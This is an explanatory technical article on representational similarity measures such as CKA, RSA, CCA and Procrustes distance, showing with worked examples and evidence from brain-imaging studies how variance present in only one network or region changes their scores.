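# How representational similarity measures respond to variance that only one network has

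## What similarity measures compare, and what unshared variance is

A representational similarity measure is a formula for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks, two layers in one network, or a network and a brain. It takes the activations that both sides produce for the same inputs and returns one number. In neuroscience the standard tool is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings to computational models. In machine learning the most familiar measure is probably centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought to network comparison in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty measures.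 Researchers use them to follow a layer through training, compare architectures, and see what an update did to a model.

For example, a researcher might run the same 1,000 prompts through a language model and a fine-tune of it (a model made by training the first, the base model, further on new data). The researcher records the activations of one layer in each and computes CKA, which runs from 0 to 1, and gets 0.7. Fine-tuning may have destroyed part of what the layer used to represent, which is the natural reading of the score. The fine-tune may also have kept everything and added something of its own, such as a response to requests it has learned to refuse. Or the two layers may hold exactly the same features, with more of the fine-tune's activity going to some of them and less to others. All three are compatible with 0.7, partly because CKA divides what the two layers have in common by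 how much each varies on its own.

### Activations as a matrix

The activations of a layer can be written as a table with n rows and p columns. Each row is the layer's activation pattern for one prompt, and each column is one unit's response across all the prompts. Language models produce a pattern for every token, so the researcher has to settle on one pattern per prompt. In *RESI*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) use the final token for one of their language models and also try the average over tokens.

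Next, we centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean, which leaves only variation across inputs. A unit that gives the same value on every prompt becomes a column of zeros. From here on, "representation" always means this centred matrix, and X and Y are the two representations being compared.

The variance of a unit is the average of its squared entries after centring. The covariance matrix Σ_X = XᵀX / n has these variances on its diagonal and the covariances between units off it, and the sum of the diagonal is the total variance of the representation. One can also measure variance along directions other than the units, such as the principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activation patterns vary most, and each later one is the direction of most variation among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Their variances add up to the same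 total.

Subtracting Y from X directly is usually pointless, because unit 17 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 17 in another, and the two layers may not even have the same number of units. A fine-tuned network does inherit its units from the base model, but the measures below don't use that correspondence. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) sorts measures by how they get around this problem. They either compare relations among inputs, which exist in both networks whatever the units are, or fit a map from one network's units to the other's.

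### Comparing relations among inputs

Two n-by-n matrices record how a representation arranges its inputs. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of activation patterns. The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) holds a distance for every pair. With squared Euclidean distance, one follows from the other:

D(i, j) = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j)

For 1,000 prompts there are 499,500 distinct pairs, and that number does not depend on the width of either layer.

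RSA computes an RDM for each side and then correlates the two. Both steps can be done in more than one way. The classical distance is correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation patterns across units. It discards each pattern's mean and overall magnitude. It also depends on which axes the units define, because rotating the activation space changes the mean that the correlation subtracts, and so changes the distances. Euclidean distance keeps magnitude and is unchanged by rotation. According to *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025), statistical arguments have since favoured squared Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance (which takes the covariance of the noise into account) and cross-validated distances (which use repeated measurements to remove the upward bias that noise gives to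 any distance).

Three measures are common for comparing the two RDMs. Cosine similarity ignores only the overall scale of the distances. Pearson correlation also ignores their average. Spearman correlation, the traditional choice, uses only their rank order.

CKA compares Gram matrices instead. With K and L for the Gram matrices of X and Y, and ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries of a matrix M, the linear version is

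CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is the CKA numerator. The second form expresses the same quantity through covariances between the units of X and the units of Y, so that comparing inputs with inputs and comparing units with units come to the same thing here. Rotating either representation, or multiplying all of it by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged.

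Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA in terms of principal components, and this form is the most useful one for what follows. Let λᵢ be the variance of the i-th component of X, μⱼ the variance of the j-th component of Y, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between the two across inputs. Then

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Every pair of components contributes its squared correlation, weighted by the variance that each of the two carries. Components with little variance hardly count.

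RSA and CKA come from separate literatures and usually give different numbers, but they are closely related. Williams shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that linear CKA equals RSA with squared Euclidean distances and cosine comparison, if the RDMs are first centred by removing their row and column means. In the formula for D(i, j) above, K(i, i) is constant along each row and K(j, j) is constant down each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred K. Both networks' RDMs have this factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine.

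RSA and CKA can disagree badly if the rows and columns of the distance matrices are not centred, even with only three inputs. Suppose one network has a single unit with activations 1, −1 and 0, and the other has a single unit with activations 1, 1 and −2. These activations are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the three inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their cosine is 1/3, which Williams reports as the lowest value that uncentred RSA can reach for three points in a plane. Their Pearson correlation is −1. Pearson correlation subtracts the grand mean of the distances, so this step does not have the same effect as centring the rows and columns. The result does not cover rank-based RSA, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse.

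### Fitting a map between units

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one weighted sum of the units of X and one of the units of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the previous one, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. This yields canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₚ, with p the width of the narrower layer, and the usual score is their mean or the mean of their squares:

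CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

CCA weights all directions equally, regardless of their variance. A direction with a millionth of the total variance counts as much toward the score as the largest principal component.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) saw this as a problem because many low-variance directions in their networks were primarily noise. Their method, singular vector CCA, first keeps only the leading principal components of each representation, normally enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on them. It still ignores differences in variance among the components it keeps.

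Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It turns Y until it lies as close to X as it can and measures what remains:

P(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY))

Here Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and nuc(M) is the sum of the singular values of M. Padding the narrower layer with columns of zeros handles differences in width. Procrustes distance is invariant only to rotation and reflection, so doubling all the activations in one representation changes it. Harvey and colleagues note that the distance is zero exactly when the two representations have the same Euclidean RDM.

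Dividing by the size of both representations gives normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

NBS(X, Y) = nuc(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The usual definition of NBS uses Gram matrices and involves no fitting. Harvey and colleagues prove that NBS is nevertheless the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, which is the angle between X and the best rotation of Y. Like CKA, NBS ignores orientation and overall scale, but its numerator sums singular values, while CKA's sums their squares.

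Procrustes distance and its angular version have a practical advantage for comparing a long series of checkpoints (copies of a model's weights from different moments in training). They satisfy the triangle inequality, so two checkpoints that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Scores based on CCA, RSA and CKA can violate this inequality, as Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. Clustering methods applied to these scores often assume that the inequality holds.

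Linear regression, finally, predicts one side from the other with whatever weights B fit best:

R²(X from Y) = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Linear regression measures the fraction of the variance of X that a linear function of Y can reproduce. Swapping X and Y gives a different number, so regression gives two scores where the other measures give one. Extra features in Y don't lower the score. The score also doesn't depend on how much of Y's variance a feature accounts for, as long as the feature is present.

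The table lists which changes to the units leave each measure unchanged. Reordering the units affects none of the measures, and centring has already removed constant shifts.

| Measure | Rotation of the units | Rescaling the whole representation | Any invertible linear map of the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| RSA, correlation distance | changes | unchanged | changes |
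| CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same components survive the cut |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | changes | changes |
| NBS | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Linear regression | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for the predictor, changes for the target |

Researchers disagree about the last column. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure whose score stays the same under any invertible linear map. There is a good argument for this, because the next layer of the network begins with a linear map of its own, which could undo the change without affecting the output. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps do affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal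 components, so the variances appear to be a real property of what a network learned. A measure that ignores them gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components and to two that agree only in their smallest. Such a measure also has a practical problem. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, every full-rank representation gets the same score. This would normally happen with a layer of 4,096 units that reads 1,000 prompts.

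### Shared variance, unshared variance and reweighting

Suppose the base model's layer holds three features of a prompt: its length, its formality, and whether it contains code. Across the 1,000 prompts, these features are uncorrelated and have variances of 5, 4 and 3. The table below shows three possible fine-tunes, one for each explanation of the 0.7. Because the features are uncorrelated, the principal-component formula for CKA reduces to the cosine between two rows of the table.

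| | Length | Formality | Code | Refusal | CKA with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tune that lost a feature | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tune that gained a feature | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tune with the same features reweighted | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |

Shared variance is variation across inputs in one representation that is linearly predictable from the other. Regression measures it directly, as R² is the fraction of variance that is shared. Unshared variance is variation in one representation that is uncorrelated with everything in the other. The fine-tune that gained a feature has 19 units of variance, of which 12 are shared with the base model. The other 7 are its response to requests it should refuse, and are unshared. All 12 of the base model's units are shared. In the derivations that follow, S is the shared signal and U is the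 part that only one representation has. Their covariance matrices are Σ_S and Σ_U, and their total variances are A and B, which are 12 and 7 here.

With the fine-tune that lost a feature, the unshared variance is in the base model, where 5 of the 12 units have no counterpart. Swapping the names of the two models would turn the loss into a gain. CKA is symmetric and has the same value in either order, so the only difference between losing a feature and gaining one is which model came first.

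Reweighting changes how much variance a shared feature carries in one model, without adding or removing information. The two models in the last row can predict each other perfectly, but the proportions of variance have changed (doubling all three variances together would have left CKA at 1). Whether that should count as a difference depends on what the measure is for. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the distance matrix as a record of the distinctions between stimuli that a representation emphasises and de-emphasises, and on that view RSA should detect reweighting. For a researcher who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model forgot something, it would be a false alarm.

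The distinction between reweighting and loss is sharp in the definitions but much less sharp in practice. If the fine-tuned network had kept prompt length with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0, CKA would still be 0.71, though regression could recover length exactly. In a network with any noise, later layers might not be able to recover it.

Real features are usually correlated, in which case part of a feature's variance is shared and the rest is not. If the refusal feature had a correlation of 0.6 with formality and none with the others, 36% of its variance would be predictable from the base model and 64% would be unshared. Throughout, "predictable" means linearly predictable. For example, a feature that varies symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, so a layer that holds only the feature shares no variance with a layer that holds only the square, even though the square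 can be computed from the feature. The other model may also have had the information behind the unshared variance, since both models read the same prompts.

All these quantities also depend on the set of inputs. If none of the 1,000 prompts calls for a refusal, the refusal feature has no variance and CKA is 1. If half of them do, the refusal feature may have more variance than any other feature in the layer.

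Unshared variance can be noise or something the network learned. Raghu and colleagues found evidence that it is noise, or at least irrelevant. They trained two copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and looked for directions the copies shared. In a layer of 512 units, the top 25 shared directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, so most of the remaining directions must have mattered little for the task. But that finding concerns classification accuracy on one set of small images, and it would be a poor guide to a fine-tuned model with a new feature that matters on only a few prompts in a thousand but determines what the model does on them.

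The formulas cannot determine which of the two it is. Suppose the refusal column were replaced with random numbers of variance 7 that happen to be uncorrelated with length, formality and code. Every variance and covariance would stay the same, and CKA, CCA, Procrustes distance, NBS and both regressions depend only on those, so their values would not change. Spearman RSA might change slightly because the distribution of distances would differ, but the new value would be no more informative about what the column is for. Repeated measurement helps with brain recordings but not here, because a network with no randomness at run time gives the same activations every time, including any that result from an accident of its starting weights.

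## Correlation between two signals: the evidence from brain imaging

The effect of unshared variance is easiest to work out when each representation has only one unit, and so is a single column of numbers. Neuroscientists encountered this form of the problem in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records a blood-oxygen signal, an indirect measure of neural activity, across the whole brain every second or two. Researchers average the signal within each region to get one time series per region, then correlate the series of two regions over a scan, with time points in place of the prompts used above. They call this correlation functional connectivity, and often interpret a change in it as a change in how strongly the two regions interact.

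The correlation between two brain-imaging signals can change even when nothing in the brain has changed. *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, a 2024 tutorial, quotes a hypothetical example in which the heart rates of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder vary differently from those of healthy volunteers. This would change the noise in the blood signal, so the correlations would differ between the groups.

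### One unit on each side

Let x = s + u and y = s + v, where s is the shared signal, u and v are the parts that only one side has, and all three are uncorrelated with each other. The covariance of x and y is then just var(s), because every other product averages to zero. Correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations:

corr(x, y) = var(s) / √((var(s) + var(u)) · (var(s) + var(v)))

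Suppose the shared component s has variance 1 and neither signal has any unshared variance. The correlation between the signals is then 1. Adding one unit of unshared variance to x lowers the correlation to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but leaves the covariance at 1.

When only one signal has unshared variance, the formula simplifies to 1/√(1 + var(u)/var(s)). A small amount of unshared variance lowers the correlation only slightly: at a tenth of the shared variance, the correlation is still 0.95. It falls to 0.5 when the unshared variance is three times the shared variance, and to 0.1 when it is 99 times.

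The correlation depends only on the ratio of var(s) to var(u), so it can't distinguish doubling var(u) from halving var(s), even though only halving var(s) shrinks the shared signal. The covariance can, because it stays the same when var(u) doubles and halves when var(s) halves.

### The case for covariance, and its limits

Cole, Yang and colleagues (2015) made this argument for brain imaging in *Functional connectivity change as shared signal dynamics*. They built pairs of artificial time series by adding up random Gaussian signals, some common to both series and some not, and varied the amounts. When the unshared part grew and the shared part stayed the same, correlation and other measures that normalise by variance fell, but covariance did not. The R and MATLAB scripts are public as ColeLab's *simplesims*.

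Cole and colleagues write "unshared signal" where many researchers would write "noise". This is the better term, since the activity may well be real.

Covariance was also misleading in some of the simulations. If a change in the recording's gain doubles x, the covariance doubles too, even though x and y are related as before. The correlation stays the same. Since each measure is unaffected by something that changes the other, Cole and colleagues propose using them together. Under their rule, the covariance conjunction, a researcher concludes that shared signal has changed only if both the correlation and the covariance change.

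The table applies the rule to five changes. At the start, s, u and v all have a variance of 1, so the correlation is 0.50 and the covariance is 1.

| Change | Correlation | Covariance | Do both change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variance of u doubles | 0.41 | 1 | no |
| x is twice as large throughout | 0.50 | 2 | no |
| The variance of s doubles | 0.67 | 2 | yes |
| Shared signal replaces half of the variance of u and of v | 0.75 | 1.5 | yes |
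| x is twice as large throughout, and u has half its old share | 0.58 | 2 | yes |

The rule gets the first three rows right. It fails in the last row because two changes unrelated to the shared signal move both measures upward. In the fourth row the shared signal did grow, so the rule correctly accepts the change, but it doesn't distinguish this case from the third. In the third row more of an existing signal was added to everything else, whereas in the fourth the two sides became synchronised while their variances stayed at 2.

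### Did the variance change enough?

Those two rows differ in their variances, and Duff, Makin and colleagues (2018) base a test on this difference in *Disambiguating brain functional connectivity*. They object that the conjunction rule checks whether covariance and correlation changed together, but not whether the variances changed enough to explain the new correlation.

Their central notion is additive signal change. A region's signal changes additively between two conditions if its signal in the second is the old signal plus a new one, and the new one is not negatively correlated with the old:

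x_B = x_A + n, with corr(x_A, n) ≥ 0

An additive change can be extra noise, or an existing component that gets stronger while the others stay the same. Changes in which a new signal replaces the old one or reverses its sign are not additive. An additive change always raises the variance. If the variance fell between the two conditions, the definition applies in reverse, and the first condition is treated as the one with the extra signal.

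If what each region gains is uncorrelated with everything in the other region, the covariance stays fixed and only the divisor grows. This gives a formula for the new correlation:

corr_B = corr_A · (σ_x,A · σ_y,A) / (σ_x,B · σ_y,B)

where σ is the standard deviation of each signal in each condition. It is the attenuation formula again, but in a form that researchers can use, because it contains no s or u, which nobody can observe. A researcher measures the variances before and after, computes what the correlation should be if only unshared signal was added, and compares that with the correlation in the data. In practice all these quantities are estimates from a short scan. Duff and colleagues therefore draw many covariance matrices that could plausibly lie behind the data, and reject the explanation only if the observed correlation falls outside the range that these predict.

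Other additive changes do not give a single prediction, because the result depends on how the new signals relate to each other and to the old ones. The method therefore computes the lowest and highest correlation that the observed variances allow.

One of the paper's simulations shows how wide this range can be. Two signals start with a correlation of 0.58, and both standard deviations rise by 20%. (A figure caption gives this as a 20% rise in variance, but the results fit only a 20% rise in standard deviation.) If the added signals are uncorrelated, the correlation falls to 0.58/1.44, or 0.40, and 95% of the simulated values lie between 0.35 and 0.46. If both regions receive the same new signal, the correlation rises to an average of between 0.64 and 0.71. If the only restriction is that the change is additive, the average minimum is 0.02 and the average maximum is 0.86. So a fairly modest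 increase in variance is compatible with almost any positive correlation, and it is often uninformative to say that an additive change could explain a result.

Another simulation added a common signal to three of ten regions. The correlations among those three rose because the new signal was variance they shared. The other seven regions did not share it, so their correlations with the three fell wherever there had been some correlation to begin with. The method correctly attributed this drop to added uncorrelated signal.

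Duff and colleagues then scanned sixteen volunteers at rest and during tasks such as watching moving shapes and tapping their fingers. They kept the data of fifteen and analyzed 33 brain regions. Additive changes could explain most of the significant changes in correlation. Watching the shapes strongly raised the variance of visual regions. Some of these regions became more correlated with each other, while a larger number of correlations with regions outside the visual system fell. Both changes are consistent with a new signal that the visual regions shared and the rest of the brain mostly lacked. Finger tapping had roughly the opposite effect. Variance in motor regions fell modestly, and many correlations dropped from about 0.2 to nearly 0.

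In the main exceptions, the cerebellum became more correlated with motor cortex during tapping although the variances hardly changed. Duff and colleagues take this as a sign of real synchronisation, as in the fourth row of the table. However, the figure caption lists these increases among the changes that additive signal can explain, so the exceptions are less certain than the main text suggests.

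The word "majority" also needs some care, because an additive explanation is the null hypothesis here and is retained whenever the data are too weak to reject it. Duff and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to reject with short scans, even when the variance has barely changed. Their scans lasted five minutes, and they cite work suggesting that scans of 13 minutes give much more stable correlations. The experiment does establish that a change in variance large enough to matter often accompanies a change in correlation, and that most studies of functional connectivity would not have checked for a change in variance.

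### Separating coupling from input

Two brain regions' signals may correlate because the regions influence each other directly or because a third source drives both. Changes in correlation also don't reliably show which connection changed. In a three-region example in *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, strengthening the influence of region 1 on region 2 raises the correlation between those two by 0.51, but the correlation between regions 2 and 3 by 0.78.

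Yu, Gratton and Smith (2023), in *From correlation to communication*, try to separate direct coupling from the two kinds of input, shared and unshared. They first use resting scans to estimate how the correlation between two regions moves with the variance of each kind of input. They then subtract the change that those inputs predict during a task. They call what remains "communication change":

communication change = Δcorr − β₀ · Δshared − β₁ · Δunshared₁ − β₂ · Δunshared₂

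The Δ terms are changes in correlation and in input variance between rest and task, with one unshared-variance term for each region. The β coefficients come from the resting scans.

In a simulation of two interacting regions, correlation rose with coupling and with shared input, and fell with unshared input. Communication change responded to coupling as strongly as correlation did, but correlation was 5 times as sensitive as communication change to shared input and 2.5 times as sensitive to unshared input. Partial correlation, a standard remedy that removes whatever the other recorded signals can predict, behaved much like ordinary correlation. These figures are probably a best case, because the method used the true inputs in the simulation. With real brains, Yu and colleagues have to estimate the inputs from neighbouring regions, counting a region as a source of shared input if it is connected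 to both members of the pair and as a source of unshared input if it is connected to only one.

In real scans of nine people, with ten sessions each, the estimated inputs explained 24.7% of the variation in correlation from one resting session to the next. They predicted changes during tasks much less well. The average correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.152, or about 2% of the variance. This may be partly because the coefficients were imprecise, since each regression estimated four numbers from only ten sessions.

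Correcting for input sometimes reversed the conclusion. When participants sorted images into categories, correlations within one attention network fell on average, while communication rose. Changes in communication also distinguished the tasks better. Task type accounted for 0.699 of their variation, compared with 0.462 for changes in correlation. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that communication tracks coupling more closely, but input variances might also explain it. The measure includes them, so if they differ between tasks, it would distinguish the tasks whether or not it had isolated coupling. No one can observe the coupling directly in these data, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

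### From one unit to many

With a single unit on each side, CKA equals the squared correlation. Adding unshared variance equal to the shared variance to one network's unit therefore lowers CKA from 1 to 0.5 because, as with correlation, the extra variance increases the denominator but not the numerator. Researchers can also compare normalised and unnormalised scores for network activations, as Cole and colleagues did for brain regions. However, the unnormalised score needs a common scale, which two networks may not have, since in many architectures the next layer's weights can undo any rescaling.

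The one-unit case understates how much information can survive in a larger layer. A single unit can only add u to s, so in the example with equal variances, the best linear prediction of s from x recovers only half the variance of s. A layer with hundreds of units can represent the new variation along a separate direction. The fine-tuned model that gained a refusal feature did this, so its activations still predict the base model's perfectly.

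CKA also depends on how the unshared variance is spread across features, not just on its total. For two signals, Duff and colleagues need only the old correlation and the standard deviations to calculate the new correlation. In the refusal example, the base model has 12 units of variance and the fine-tune has 19. The one-unit formula gives a correlation of 0.79 for those totals, or 0.63 when squared. The actual CKA was 0.71, with all 7 extra units in one feature. If the fine-tune had instead gained seven features with a variance of 1 each, uncorrelated with one another and with everything else, the total would still be 19, but CKA would be 0.94.

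## Derivations for CKA and RSA

A short formula explains why CKA falls less when several features split the same unshared variance. RSA follows this formula under some conditions but deviates greatly from it under others.

### A formula for CKA

Let one representation hold only the shared signal, Y = S. Let the other hold the same signal plus something of its own, X = S + U, with every column of U uncorrelated with every column of S. The number of inputs cancels out of CKA, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows in a few lines, so covariance matrices are all we need:

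CKA(X, Y) = ‖Σ_XY‖² / (‖Σ_X‖ ‖Σ_Y‖)

Here Σ_XY holds the covariances between the units of X and the units of Y. (Statisticians call the same quantity the RV coefficient, as Klabunde and colleagues note.)

Because U does not covary with S, Σ_XY is just Σ_S. The covariance of Y is also Σ_S, and the covariance of X is Σ_S + Σ_U. Substituting these gives

CKA = ‖Σ_S‖² / (‖Σ_S + Σ_U‖ ‖Σ_S‖) = ‖Σ_S‖ / ‖Σ_S + Σ_U‖

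U does not appear in the numerator of CKA, so it affects CKA only through the denominator, as in the single-unit case. The formula also covers networks whose units do not correspond, because rotating Y leaves CKA unchanged.

If Y has unshared variance too, so that Y = S + V with V uncorrelated with both S and U, the second divisor grows as well:

CKA = ‖Σ_S‖² / (‖Σ_S + Σ_U‖ ‖Σ_S + Σ_V‖)

This is the product of the scores that X and Y would each get against S alone. Suppose two fine-tunes of one base model each gain a feature that the other lacks, so each scores 0.71 against the base model. They then score 0.5 against each other, although both contain everything in the base model's layer.

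### Why concentration matters

The squared norm of a covariance matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues are the variances of the principal components. Because the variances are squared, a given amount of variance adds more to the sum when it is concentrated in fewer directions. A variance of 0.1 in one direction contributes 0.01, while the same variance divided equally among 100 directions contributes 100 × 0.001², or 0.0001.

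Expanding the divisor separates this effect from a second one:

‖Σ_S + Σ_U‖² = ‖Σ_S‖² + 2⟨Σ_S, Σ_U⟩ + ‖Σ_U‖²

The middle term depends on how much U and S overlap, and is zero if U occupies only directions of activation space that S does not use. The last term depends on how concentrated the unshared variance is.

Suppose the shared signal has 100 directions with a variance of 0.01 each, so its total variance is 1 and ‖Σ_S‖² is 0.01. One network gains 0.1 of unshared variance. The table lists four places where this variance could go. The last column is the regression score for predicting Y from X.

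| Location of the unshared variance | ‖Σ_U‖² | 2⟨Σ_S, Σ_U⟩ | ‖Σ_X‖² | CKA | Fraction of Y that X predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new direction | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 100 new directions | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| All 100 shared directions | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0121 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| One shared direction | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0220 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

CKA can be lower even when more of the shared signal survives. It is 0.71 with one new direction, although no signal is lost. With noise in all the shared directions, CKA is 0.91, although 9% of Y can no longer be recovered from X.

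For unshared variance in new directions, the formula can be put in terms of total variances. The participation ratio of a representation is its squared total variance divided by the sum of its squared eigenvalues. It works as an effective count of directions: it is 100 for 100 equal directions, and 2.9 for the base model with variances 5, 4 and 3. With A and B as the total variances of S and U, and d_S and d_U as their participation ratios,

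CKA = 1 / √(1 + (B/A)² · d_S/d_U)

A new feature that lies in a single new direction therefore lowers CKA more when the shared variance is spread over more directions. If the feature's variance is a tenth of the total shared variance, CKA is 0.995 when the shared signal has one direction, 0.95 when it has ten directions of equal variance, 0.71 when it has a hundred and 0.30 when it has a thousand.

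### When one common direction dominates

Squaring can also hide differences. Suppose two representations, X and Y, each have a total variance of 1, half of it in one direction that they share. The other half is spread over 50 directions with a variance of 0.01 each, and none of X's 50 directions correlates with any of Y's. The numerator is 0.5² = 0.25, and each squared norm in the divisor is 0.25 + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255. CKA is 0.25/0.255, or 0.98, although neither representation can predict more than half of the other's variance.

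This can also happen when the common direction holds less than half the variance. If it holds 20% and the remaining 80% lies in unshared directions of 1% each, CKA is still 0.83. CKA falls to 0.53 if the common direction holds 10%, and to 0.21 if it holds 5%.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive what happens when a single component stops being shared. They split a dataset into its principal components and replace one of them, the k-th, with random noise of the same variance. The original and the altered version then share every component except that one. With λᵢ for the variance of component i, the scores are approximately

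CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

The first line is the two-sided formula above, with the old component as U and its replacement as V. CKA falls by the component's share of the squared eigenvalues, and NBS falls by its share of the variance. With the variances from the last example, replacing one of the 1% components lowers CKA by 0.0004 and NBS by 0.01. Replacing the dominant component lowers CKA to 0.02 and NBS to 0.5.

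Cloos and colleagues checked both formulas on five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, covering prefrontal, motor and visual areas. CKA fell with the square of the replaced component's variance and NBS fell in proportion to it, both close to the predicted curves. This is a fairly mild test because the formulas are exact when the random replacement is uncorrelated with the remaining components. The recordings add only that chance correlations stay small with realistic numbers of rows, here between 270 and 3,910.

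### Small changes

CKA also responds very little to small changes. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, consider a representation X and a slightly altered version X + E, and prove that

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms

To first order in E, the numerator and divisor of CKA change by the same amount, so the changes cancel and only squared terms remain. Halving a small change therefore cuts its effect on CKA to about a quarter. Any smooth score that reaches its maximum when the two representations are identical also has no first-order change at that point.

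"First order" refers here to the amplitude of the activations. Variance is amplitude squared, so the surviving term is proportional to the variance of the perturbation. For unshared variance the formula for CKA is more specific than the bound. If a small U lies in directions that S already uses, then

1 − CKA ≈ ⟨Σ_S, Σ_U⟩ / ‖Σ_S‖²

If it lies in new directions this term is zero, which leaves

1 − CKA ≈ ‖Σ_U‖² / (2‖Σ_S‖²)

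Now the loss in CKA scales with the square of the variance, or the fourth power of the amplitude. In the example with 100 shared directions, reducing the unshared variance in one new direction from 0.1 to 0.01 raises CKA from 0.71 to 0.995. The general bound is much looser. For all four placements in the table, it gives only an upper limit of about 2 on 1 − CKA, which holds for any two representations.

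This matters for the experiments in the same paper, where Usama and Chang compared the activations of language models with and without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message). They counted a layer as modified if CKA fell below 0.95. Across fourteen models, prompts that assign a persona modified 50.3% of layers on average, and safety instructions modified 7.3%. They concluded that safety instructions barely alter the computation.

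In a layer with 100 equal shared directions, CKA falls to 0.95 when the unshared variance reaches 3.3% of the shared variance if it all lies in one new direction, or 33% if it is spread evenly over 100. A shift that is the same for every token does not affect CKA, because centring removes it. A safety instruction could therefore add a small or constant signal that later layers use while CKA stays above the threshold. Usama and Chang's linear classifiers could identify the category of the prompt at every layer, including those classed as unmodified by their CKA scores. They take this to mean that the model encodes a safety instruction but that the instruction has little effect on what the model does. That may be right, but a high CKA is weak evidence for it.

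### Reweighting by duplicating units

CKA can fall almost as much when both networks have the same features but weight them differently. In the example with 100 shared directions, suppose the extra 0.1 of variance amplifies one shared feature, raising its variance from 0.01 to 0.11 without adding noise. CKA is then 0.74, compared with 0.71 when the extra variance is a new feature and 0.67 when it is noise added to a shared one.

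Reweighting need not change what a network computes. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and ask which changes to the weights leave the output the same for every possible input. They prove that a broad class of such changes affects the hidden activations in only three ways:

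- Scaling: with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activations and leaves the output alone.
- Duplication: a unit can have several copies that divide its outgoing weights among them.
- Addition: the layer can gain units that the output does not use, or whose contributions cancel.

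Scaling and duplication are forms of reweighting, while addition can introduce unshared variance that has no function. In a small logical task (XOR, which outputs true when exactly one of two inputs is on), Theiss and colleagues found pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices, and others that compute different functions but have highly correlated Gram matrices.

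Duplication alone can take CKA as close to zero as one likes, according to Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*. Their construction starts from a layer with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other network has one copy of the first and M of the second. In each network the copies divide the outgoing weight of the original, so the outputs are identical. The layers also predict each other perfectly by linear regression. M identical units amount to one direction with M times the variance, so CKA is the cosine between (M, 1) and (1, M):

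CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

Two copies give 0.8, three give 0.6, ten give 0.2 and a hundred give 0.02.

The result depends on the networks duplicating different features. If only one network duplicates a feature and the other keeps one copy of each, CKA never falls below 0.71 in a layer with two equal features, but it can fall towards 0.1 in a layer with 100.

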